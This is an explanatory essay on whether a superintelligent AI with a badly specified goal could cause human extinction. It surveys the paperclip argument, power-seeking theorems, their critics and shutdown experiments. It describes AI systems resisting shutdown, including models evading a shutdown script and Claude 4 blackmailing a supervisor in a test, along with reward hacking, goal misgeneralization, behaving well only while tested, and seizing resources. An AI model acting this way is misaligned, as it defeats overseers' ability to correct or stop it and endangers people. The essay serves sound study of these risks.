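# Could a superintelligent AI given a badly specified everyday goal cause human extinction, and should progress be limited because of it?

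## The question and the steps of the argument

Some AI researchers argue that an artificial intelligence far more capable than people could cause human extinction while carrying out a harmless instruction. Suppose the owner of an automated factory tells such a system to make as many bottles as it can. The system improves the production line, then buys more sand and electricity, then takes over other factories. It prevents anyone from switching it off, because that would stop it from making more bottles. Eventually it uses the land, energy and materials that people need to live for making bottles, and people die out. Nobody asked for this, and the system doesn't act out of hatred. The best-known version of the story uses paperclips instead of bottles.

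Whether a superintelligent AI given a badly specified everyday goal could cause human extinction is a separate question from whether companies and governments should slow or forbid AI development because of that possibility. A person can consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second.

### Superintelligence, objectives and side effects

A superintelligence is an AI more capable than humans in virtually every domain. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, but they do nothing else. A superintelligence would outdo people at chemistry, engineering, persuasion, military planning and AI research itself. No such system exists. The term refers only to what a system can do and doesn't imply consciousness or feelings. A superintelligence would also be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for an AI that matches people across most intellectual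 work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), covers a system that equals the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence to later work.

An objective is whatever people build, train or tell a system to achieve. Programmers of early game-playing machines wrote it by hand, as a rule that gave points for each piece and for mobility. Developers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, instead start by training a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which gives it knowledge but no task. They then train it on rewards: the model attempts many tasks, human raters or automatic tests score each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After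 enough rounds the model behaves as if it were pursuing an objective, but nobody wrote that objective down, and developers cannot reliably work it out from the numbers. Finally, the model receives written instructions, first standing rules from the developer and then a request from the user, which is the only part the factory owner in the story supplies.

A misspecified objective leaves out or distorts something that the people who set it care about. The owner cares about the workers, the town's water supply and selling the bottles, but the instruction mentions only bottles. Training rewards can have the same fault, because developers have to reward something they can measure, and this proxy reward rarely fully matches what they want.

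A badly specified objective can lead to two kinds of problems, reward hacking and side effects. In reward hacking, the system scores well without doing what its developers intended. For example, if a sensor counts bottles as they pass, the system might move one bottle past it again and again. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses another common name for this, specification gaming. A side effect is a consequence that the objective does not mention. For example, the system might make real bottles, exactly as instructed, but cause damage elsewhere. The extinction scenario mainly involves side effects.

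An objective that leaves something out can be as bad as one that opposes it. Suppose a town has 100 units of electricity and each unit makes 1,000 bottles. If the factory gets *b* units, it makes 1,000*b* bottles and households get 100 − *b* units. A system that maximises bottles will choose *b* = 100 and leave the households with nothing, because its objective gives them zero weight and the last unit of electricity still yields more bottles. If the owner orders 20,000 bottles instead, a system that stops when the order is filled uses 20 units and leaves 80 for everyone else. Much therefore depends on whether an objective has a stopping point, and on whether a system would have some reason to go past it.

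### Norbert Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener used the bottle factory example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) to make the more modest point that an owner who programs a factory for maximum productivity may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener was writing about programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of training, could beat the people who had programmed them. He concluded that a machine could exceed its designer's understanding even though the designer could, in theory, still criticize it.

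The danger Wiener described has two parts. One is literal-mindedness, which he illustrated with the monkey's paw, a talisman that grants wishes. In the story, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. The other is speed. The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns, because he could not have found the counter-spell in his master's books in time. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

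Wiener's gravest case was a machine that learns from war games when to press the button in a push-button war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. He also rejected the assumption that rushing to use new powers is always best, though he proposed no limit on research and asked only that people think hard about where new techniques might lead. The bottle factory in his example does not defend itself or spread. Later writers added a machine that outperforms its owners at everything and has no reason to stop.

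### The seven steps

With those additions, the argument from a badly specified goal to a policy of restraint runs as follows.

1. People will build a superintelligence. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle in current methods that would hold AI at the human level, though forecasts of the date vary widely.
2. It will pursue its objective without limit. It will go on looking for more bottles after the point at which any owner would call the job done.
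3. The objective will omit things people need. The fault may lie in the instruction or in the training.
4. Pursuing the objective will take resources from people or remove them as obstacles. Energy, money and continued operation help with almost any task. A system may therefore seek them as instrumental goals, which it pursues only as means to its final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake.
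5. People will not be able to correct it in time. It may act too fast, conceal what it is doing or resist shutdown. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and capability grows rapidly, would leave people still less time.
6. The harm will reach extinction. Everyone dies, including people far from any factory or data centre.
7. Slowing development reduces this risk by more than it costs. The costs include the benefits of AI that people would receive later or not at all.

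Extinction by this route requires all of the first six steps, so modest doubts about each can make the whole much less likely. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all six is about 53 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is under 2 per cent. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual study of possible failures, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) caution that evidence for one step in such a chain is not evidence for the others, and that blocking one step leaves other routes to catastrophe open. They also say that whether a system seeks resources, as in step 4, depends on the system and the constraints around it.

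Step 6 is harder to support than it may seem, because people live in scattered places under very different conditions, and some might adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives one general answer, called the "Human Fragility Argument". People need air, food and temperatures within narrow limits, so most possible future states of the Earth would kill them. An AI powerful enough to transform the planet would therefore probably produce one of these deadly states if people deployed it without any effort to make it safe.

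That answer is weaker than it looks, because counting possible states doesn't show how probable they are, and developers who choose objectives and test their systems are not picking a future at random. The paper concedes that the odds depend on how much effort people put into safety, and that without a rigorous theory of human survival nobody can say how large the risk from a particular system is. The argument still supports a narrower claim, that human survival is not guaranteed in every outcome a powerful system might bring about.

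Step 7 compares the benefits and drawbacks of limiting progress, so it depends on more than the probability of extinction. Even a small risk could justify slowing down if doing so works and has few drawbacks, but a measure that fails to reduce the risk would not be justified even if the risk were large.

### Extinction, accident and the origin of the goal

Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, and it can happen without extinction. Under the definitions that Sienicki and Sienicki use, people might lose all meaningful influence over the course of civilisation, with no realistic way to regain it, and still live in material comfort. This could happen without a crisis if institutions handed over one decision after another. In the bottle story, steps 1 to 5 could all hold and the system could end up controlling every power station while some people survived on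 what was left. Showing that an AI would take control is therefore not enough to show that it would kill everyone.

The line between accident and malice is harder to draw. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort imagined extinctions by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. In their accidental scenario, which involves no single bad instruction, robots gain legal rights, displace people from work and politics, and cover farmland with solar panels because crops pay less, until most of the remaining humans starve. Yet even in this scenario, machines deliberately kill violent protesters as pests. The system in the bottle story also kills deliberately, if only as a means, when engineers come to switch it off.

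Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish between misuse, mistakes and misalignment. In misuse, a user directs the AI to do harm. In a mistake, the AI does not know that its actions will cause harm. For example, it might overload a power line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The researchers expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary testing and other safety engineering work well when there is no adversary. A superintelligence would presumably foresee that people die without food or electricity, so the disaster at the bottle factory would be a case of misalignment, even though the owner caused it by accident. Ordinary precautions against error would therefore not be enough to prevent it.

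An AI can also learn a harmful goal when its intended goal was specified correctly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that learn a goal which fits the training situations, then pursue it competently in new situations where it no longer fits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent that was correctly rewarded if and only if it collected a coin. During training, collecting the coin was closely correlated with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. It was therefore pursuing the wrong goal when reaching the end no longer meant collecting the coin.

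Step 3 can therefore come true in two ways, and careful wording guards against only one of them. Even if the owner writes a flawless instruction, training may have given the factory some other goal. But if training produces systems that understand what people mean and act on it, a careless instruction may do little harm.

### The camps

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control over a superintelligence, and some who share his view want development halted. Yann LeCun, another computer scientist, expects gradual progress, with engineers adding safeguards and countermeasures as they go. The Google DeepMind researchers take the danger seriously and work on ways to build AGI safely. Others see people as the source of danger, through misuse, concentrated power or the harms AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025)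 reconstructs one version of that position, in which AI threatens humanity only through human frailty, society has good reasons to reduce that frailty anyway, and AI takeover scenarios therefore deserve few resources of their own.

These camps disagree mostly about causes and forecasts, rather than about whether extinction would be bad. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast from 2018 to 2026, a sample that leans towards prominent technologists. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. They compared opposing conclusions in pairs to find root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. On average, 40.1 per cent of the roots concerned causes and 25.7 per cent forecasts, compared with 19.0 per cent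 for facts and 11.1 per cent for values. Yampolskiy and LeCun, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure. Koçak and colleagues trace the wider debate to a similar split, between those who see AI as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and those who see it as a process that exceeds human foresight.

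## The paperclip factory

The paperclip version of the story dates from 2003, and two people have a claim to it. On 11 March that year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists. In it he mentioned in passing a machine intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. That summer Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, presented a paper with the same example at a conference in Baden-Baden. Authors write conference papers months ahead, so the dates don't settle who thought of it first. Yudkowsky believes he described the idea in an earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it.

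Bostrom and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from the paperclip story. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom imagined well-meaning programmers who "make a big mistake in designing its goal system" and so produce a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky explained in 2018 that he had meant a different failure, in which the developers lose control over what the machine values and it ends up with a goal that looks random to humans. A tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip happens to satisfy that goal using the fewest resources. A better-designed goal would save everyone in Bostrom's version but not in Yudkowsky's, because there the machine never took on the goal its developers chose.

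### From paperclips to human deaths

Both versions rely on two claims that Bostrom (2012) named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be highly skilled in this sense and use that skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

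Bostrom argues that a superintelligent machine might keep making paperclips even if, as many people first assume, it would realise that they don't matter. According to the philosopher David Hume, a belief about what is good doesn't lead anyone to act unless they also have a relevant desire. Even if Hume was wrong, a machine might have a desire strong enough to override such beliefs, or might plan superbly but be unable to grasp moral facts.

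The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't show how likely a real system is to have a paperclip goal. Bostrom did add that a simple goal like this would be easier to build than human-like values. That seems right if programmers write the machine's goal by hand, but it is much less obvious for a model trained on human writing.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some means are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival is the clearest example. Like the bottle factory, the paperclip machine has a reason to stay on even if it has no fear of death. It also has a reason to protect its goal. If the owner reprograms it to make staples, fewer paperclips will exist, and the machine judges the change by its current goal. Bostrom considers protecting the goal more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself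 and so need not care about any one copy. In his 2003 paper, he used the same reasoning to argue that a superintelligence with a truly friendly top goal would stay friendly.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes the claim that rational agents protect their goals. It argues that an agent isn't irrational for dropping a goal, because afterwards it no longer has that goal to pursue. If so, rationality alone would not make the machine resist its owner. But a machine that ranks its present options by the number of paperclips it expects from each would still rank letting its owner change its goal near the bottom.

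Better technology lets the machine make more paperclips from the same steel, and clearer thinking helps it make good decisions at every stage. Bostrom notes that both have drawbacks, and that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may gain little from becoming more intelligent. The last item on his list, acquiring resources, matters most for the extinction scenario. Matter and energy are useful for almost any project, and a machine with advanced technology could always use more of them, if only to build backups and defences.

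People matter to the machine's plans because they might switch it off and because, as Bostrom puts it, "they certainly constitute physical resources". Suppose the machine expects to make 100 million tonnes of paperclips if it lives alongside people, and 200 million if it seizes everything they use. If it tries and fails, people destroy it and it makes none. An attack with a 40 per cent chance of success would yield 80 million tonnes on average, so the machine does better by cooperating. If the chance rises to 60 per cent, the average rises to 120 million and the machine attacks. Its goal is the same in both cases, and it gives human lives no value in either. Bostrom concludes that good behaviour does not guarantee safety if the machine behaves well only as a means to its goal.

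The outcome in this example also depends heavily on how powerful the machine is. Bostrom says that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks easy ways to gather resources or faces rivals of similar power. His strongest conclusions apply to an agent that nobody can oppose, which he calls a singleton.

### An order with an upper limit

Asking for a fixed number of paperclips, as with the order for 20,000 bottles, might not make the system stop. Bostrom describes one that keeps going after it has filled an order for 32.

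Suppose the machine values the outcome at 1 if exactly 32 good paperclips exist and at 0 otherwise. The expected value of any plan is then the probability that the order is complete. After making the paperclips, the machine is 99 per cent sure that it has completed the order. It might have miscounted, or one might be bent, so it checks. If each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, its confidence rises to 99.9 per cent, then 99.99, but never reaches 100. The tenth check adds less than a billionth of a percentage point, but the machine keeps checking if doing so doesn't reduce the value of the outcome and no other action is worth more. It can then use any amount of energy and material for better sensors, more computers and guards for the 32 paperclips.

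Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a similar case, which *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) retells. People ask a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. One proof would complete the job, but more computing power makes finding it more likely, so the machine turns the planet, and everyone on it, into computers.

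An agent would keep checking its work endlessly only if it maximises the probability of success and isn't penalised for the resources it uses. A small penalty for using electricity would outweigh the benefit of a tenth check. An instruction to stop at 99 per cent confidence would also end the checking, although it doesn't by itself rule out an extravagant plan that also reaches 99 per cent. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. If any increase in probability counts, endless checking promotes the goal of making 32 paperclips, but on a stricter account it might not.

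### The power-seeking theorem

Bostrom argued from examples, and critics suspected him of imagining machines as ambitious people. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a mathematical result. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a numerical reward in each. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible.

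In their small example, the agent can leave its starting point by entering a room on the left, entering a room on the right, or shutting down, and it can never return. Shutdown is a single, permanent state. The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in either. The left-hand room also has two, but the agent can stay in only one of them and can visit the other only by moving back and forth.

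Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from there. For each possible reward function, they take the value V of the best policy from that state and subtract the reward R of the state itself, since the agent had no control over where it started. They average the result over all the reward functions and rescale it so that it stays finite:

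POWER = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V − R)

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down receives the shutdown state's reward, which averages 1/2. In the right-hand room, it can choose the better of two states, and the higher of their rewards averages 2/3. The left-hand room falls in between, averaging about 0.58 when the agent weights rewards in the far future almost as much as present ones.

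Going right gives an agent more power in this sense, but that doesn't yet show that the agent would go right. To show that, Turner and colleagues swap rewards between the two rooms. If a set of rewards makes left the best choice, exchanging the rewards of matching states makes right the best choice. Every set that favours left therefore has a counterpart that favours right, but some sets that favour right have no counterpart that favours left. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour the side with more options.

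Similar reasoning applies to shutdown. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward looks for the best state to end up in. It could stay permanently in four states: shutdown, one on the left and two on the right. If rewards are assigned at random, shutdown is best at most a quarter of the time, and that share shrinks as the world outside shutdown gets larger. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

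The theorem does not assume anything like a human instinct, which undercuts the objection that only human-like machines would avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that it has wide limits. It covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and see only part of the real world. They describe one environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, and they say there is not yet a formal understanding of when power-seeking disempowers others.

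### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither Bostrom's reasoning nor the theorem supports a prediction of catastrophe. Bostrom's thesis, he says, runs together the claim that power would help with many goals and the claim that many agents will pursue it. The second doesn't follow from the first. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Predicting catastrophe requires the even stronger claim that many agents will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

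A defender of the argument can reply that a misspecified objective omits the values that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank. Someone with no scruples and no risk of capture would take the money. This reply works for the paperclip machine, which by construction cares only about paperclips. For real systems, Thorstad answers that the defender must show how badly misaligned they will be. An agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be catastrophic, an agent would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so strongly that the amount it could gain would outweigh that harm.

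Thorstad finds no evidence of misalignment on that scale. He says the known cases of training gone wrong come mostly from very simple systems, and he expects broader training to make such errors less likely. He also doubts that a system with a good grasp of language and morality would read an instruction literally. This is his most important objection, because answering it takes evidence about what training produces, not just general facts about goals.

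He makes three further points against the theorem itself. First, Turner and colleagues' result doesn't show that an AI would try to disempower humanity, though avoiding shutdown would help one that was already trying. They define power as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

He then replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has 97 states. The two rooms have three places to settle, which brings the total to 100. If rewards are assigned at random, the best one is in Dreamland about 97 times in 100. The same theorem now implies that most reward functions lead the agent to enter Dreamland and stay there.

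Defenders can accept this result, but then engineers can easily fix the problem by building a Dreamland and telling the agent about it. Or defenders can reply that a sensible agent would see 97 ways of counting sheep as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for that reply, but it abandons the argument from counting states, because if the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, neither does the fact that shutdown is only one state.

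Thorstad's last point is that counting the ways an agent's rewards could be rearranged doesn't show how the agent is likely to act. An agent that values shutdown at 3, both states on the left at 2 and both on the right at 1 will shut down. Swapping the values of shutdown and a state on the right would make it go right instead. Most such rearrangements favour staying on, but the agent acts on the values it has. Similarly, Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives those two outcomes would make him a robber, but that hardly shows he might easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

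Permuting rewards can therefore show that avoiding shutdown doesn't depend on some peculiar goal, but it can't show how likely a particular training process is to produce a goal that favors avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, saying that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely in practice than others.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar had already considered only the goals consistent with how an agent had behaved in training, rather than all possible goals. Under simplifying assumptions, they found that the agent would still probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This result is more relevant to trained agents than one about all possible goals, but it treats training as a random choice among the goals that fit, an assumption Thorstad doubts.

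Defenders can also make their case without the counting. The paperclip machine gains nothing from counting sheep in Dreamland, because its goal is to make paperclips in the outside world. Bostrom's original argument relies on this kind of cause and effect, so Dreamland doesn't refute it. But the argument applies only to agents with goals about the outside world, and the theorem was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary.

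### An agent with random desires

J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, grants the defenders more than Thorstad does but is still sceptical. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Every way the world could turn out gets a random score for how well it would satisfy her. The expected score is the same for every world, scores above and below it are equally likely, and knowing one world's score reveals nothing about another's. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected score.

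Under these assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer one act as the other in any one-off choice between two, such as seizing the world's steel or leaving it alone. With three or more acts, she is more likely to prefer those that leave less to chance. An act with a single certain result might lead to the world she likes best or the one she likes least. An act with many possible results mixes good and bad, so its expected score tends to stay near the average and is seldom the highest.

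Gallow measures this by squaring the probability of each of an act's possible results, adding the squares and taking the square root of the sum. The number is 1 for an act with only one possible result and about 0.71, the square root of 1/4 + 1/4, for a coin toss between two results. If the random scores follow a bell curve, the spread of an act's expected score is proportional to this number, and an act with a wider spread is more likely to be the best.

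In sequences of choices, Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's desires, as Bostrom predicted, and towards acts that leave more choices for later. Gallow finds no bias towards survival, cleverness, technology or resources as such. Pursuing these can even interfere with a goal. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources delays the delivery. Gallow concludes that the biases are at best weak support for a prediction of catastrophe.

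Critics have disputed the assumption that each world's score is independent of the rest. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one, so its scores for similar worlds will be similar. In that case, controlling more steel helps systematically. Another objection is that the even odds between two acts hold only when each act is a complete plan. Improving one's tools opens up many plans, which gives it more ways to be the best first move.

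Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft posted for discussion, agreed that the number of plans favours such opening moves. But the moves also leave more to chance, which counts against them, and Gallow didn't know which effect was stronger. Gallow asked those who disliked the random scores which probability distribution should replace them. The question is fair, and it is difficult for both sides, because if nobody can defend a distribution over the goals an AI might have, nobody can use one to show that catastrophe is likely or unlikely.

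### Goals that nobody wrote down

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares avoid that problem in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because they consider goals that arise during training, not goals that are written by programmers or drawn at random. They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so a trained system may contain something that works like a goal but isn't the one the developers wanted.

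Their model is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left surviving offspring, and it produced people who enjoy sweet and fatty food, because those tastes led to calories in the ancestral environment. People today have options their ancestors lacked, and they eat ice cream, use contraception, and sweeten drinks with sucralose, which gives the body almost no energy. Someone who knew only what natural selection rewarded would hardly have predicted any of this.

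Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's preferences to be related to its training in a similarly indirect way. While the AI is weak, pleasing its users may be the easiest way to satisfy those preferences. Once it can remake its surroundings, they argue, it will find other ways to satisfy them, and the arrangement it likes best will almost certainly not include living people. From there the scenario is the same as for the paperclip machine. They claim they can predict the outcome without predicting the steps, as one can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without predicting its moves. Their institute has proposed a treaty to stop anyone from building such systems.

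This version is harder to dismiss than the one with random goals because it gives a cause for the mismatch and fits Yudkowsky's account of what the paperclips were meant to illustrate. Its weak point is the comparison with evolution, which never examined or corrected its products, while developers repeatedly test and retrain their systems. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the tests take place while the system lacks the power to act on its stranger preferences, and that a capable system might behave well because it knows people are testing it.

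Another doubt, which Thorstad raised, is how large the mismatch would be. People who eat ice cream still love their children. An AI that kept even a modest concern for humans, among many odd preferences, might leave them a planet, because losing one planet would matter little to an agent with the resources of a galaxy. The book's title is true only if that concern is practically zero or takes a form that living people don't satisfy. The evolutionary comparison allows for this but doesn't establish it.

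### What remains of the seven steps

The paperclip argument assumes step 1, that people will build a superintelligence, and has no bearing on step 7, the benefits and drawbacks of slowing down. Step 2, pursuit without limit, holds for an agent that maximises an expected score with no penalty for using resources, even if its goal is a fixed number of paperclips, but not for an agent that stops once it is sure enough that it has met its goal. Neither Bostrom nor Turner and colleagues show which kind of agent training would produce.

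Step 3, an objective that omits things people need, remains possible. Orthogonality means that intelligence alone can't be relied on to correct the fault, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe how it could arise without anyone writing a bad instruction. Thorstad's critique is strongest against the claim that the fault would be large enough to kill people.

Step 4 is the strongest of the steps when stated as a conditional. An agent has a reason to take what people live on if it wants as much as possible of something in the outside world, places no value on people and can take resources with little effort or risk. Gallow's results suggest that rationality alone does not imply this for goals in general.

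Step 5 is the claim that people will not be able to correct the system in time. The theorem gives a reason why a system might try to avoid shutdown under idealised conditions, but it doesn't show that the system could succeed. Step 6, extinction, has no independent support, because Bostrom's story assumes a machine powerful enough to turn the planet into factories.

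## The cure for cancer and the literal reading of instructions

Unlike 200 million tonnes of paperclips, a cure for cancer is something people want. In a passage Thorstad quotes from the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, imagines people asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of the disease every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read the entire biomedical literature and come up with millions of untested compounds that might work. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour so that it can test the compounds on them, because that is the fastest way to find a cure.

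The instruction penalises only delay. Asking for consent, testing on mice and waiting for volunteers all take time, so a system that only minimises time skips them. Russell's story ends with the tumours, and whether everyone would then die depends on how soon the cure arrives. But we can use it to examine two steps of the argument in a more realistic setting than a paperclip factory: whether an objective would leave out what people need, and whether people could correct the system in time.

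### The objection from common sense

Many people respond that a system clever enough to do all this would know that nobody wanted it. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that such stories depend on an AI brilliant enough to master physics and brain science but foolish enough to wreak havoc through an elementary misunderstanding. He considers weighing conflicting aims part of intelligence, so engineers could not build an intelligent system that lacked this ability. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar objection to Russell's book in 2019, saying that general intelligence can't exist without common sense and social judgement.

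In a public exchange with Russell in 2019, Yann LeCun said that only very foolish designers would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without any safeguards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2015 interview with him for a related view, that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. The paper counters with Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which applies instrumental convergence to survival.

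The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini updated this objection in 2023, and Thorstad endorses their version. They argue that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. Russell's example would be plausible if programmers had to write "cure cancer" as a formula, but it is less plausible for a machine that takes requests in English and has been trained on what people have written about medical experiments on unwilling subjects.

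The usual reply is that a machine can understand an intention without being motivated by it. A con artist understands what the victim wants and uses that knowledge to take the victim's money. Similarly, the cancer machine might understand exactly why people would hate its plan, and use this to predict who would try to stop it. If intelligence includes good judgement about aims by definition, as Pinker suggests, then the danger comes from a machine that is not fully intelligent in his sense but still plans better than any human.

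A machine might even act on one human preference and ignore the rest, without misunderstanding anything. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an imaginary AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It asks people what the colour is, learns that it's red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

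This reply refutes the claim that a clever machine *must* do what people mean, but not Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim, which is about what training tends to produce. A language model learns what people want and learns to act on it in overlapping stages of training, and the two may well develop together. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model would still act on what people want when given harder tasks and more freedom.

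### A chatbot's refusal

Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. Then he asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up its research. Its answer was no, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering without creating unnecessary harm. Thorstad had not mentioned saving lives or suffering. The model added these aims itself, whereas Russell's machine follows its instruction literally.

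The exchange is much weaker evidence about what a system would do than about what it understands. Thorstad's question named the atrocity, so the model only had to condemn it. An agent running a research programme would have to notice the harm without being told, and the harm might be spread over thousands of steps that each look like ordinary laboratory work. GPT-4o also gave up nothing by refusing, since it had no laboratory, no deadline and no reward for finding a cure.

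Training on outcomes could make a model's actions differ from its answers. Suppose developers further train a chatbot that gives ethical answers to work as a research agent, rewarding it for each compound that passes a test. If a harmful shortcut sometimes works and the scoring doesn't catch it, the agent may learn to take it. Its answers about tumours may stay the same, because this training doesn't score them. Thorstad would reply that a broadly trained model is likely to act ethically in new work too. That may be right, but a conversation with the model can't settle it.

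Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence of how far plain instructions govern what models do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to solve. The models ran a command to fetch each new problem, and partway through they learned that running it again would start a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found a way to continue with the problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

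Nobody had yet told the models that shutting down mattered more than solving the maths problems. When Schlatter and colleagues told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers added that the models should comply even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4's resistance was still 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent only when they told the model that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others. Grok 4 could surely have explained what the milder instructions meant, but it often went on solving problems anyway.

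Other results suggest that ambiguous instructions, rather than defiance, explain the resistance. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that three leading models stopped resisting when told that they could shut down by continuing to request problems. The resistance also disappeared when the researchers gave a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace the models after their deletion. In a separate test with fictional emails, Anthropic's Claude 4 blackmailed a supervisor to prevent its shutdown, conduct that a chatbot would presumably condemn if asked about it. A closer test of Thorstad's exchange would be to ask a model about a harmful shortcut, then give it the tools to take the shortcut and a reward for the result.

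### The off-switch game

Russell's remedy is to build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, rather than to word instructions better. The machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine would treat "cure cancer as quickly as possible" as one piece of evidence about what people want, alongside everything they do to avoid getting tumours, and not as its objective.

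Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues used a simple game to show why this machine would let people switch it off. The machine can take an action, such as starting a drug trial, whose value to the human is U. Only the human knows U. The machine has three options. It can disable the switch and act, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to either let it continue or switch it off.

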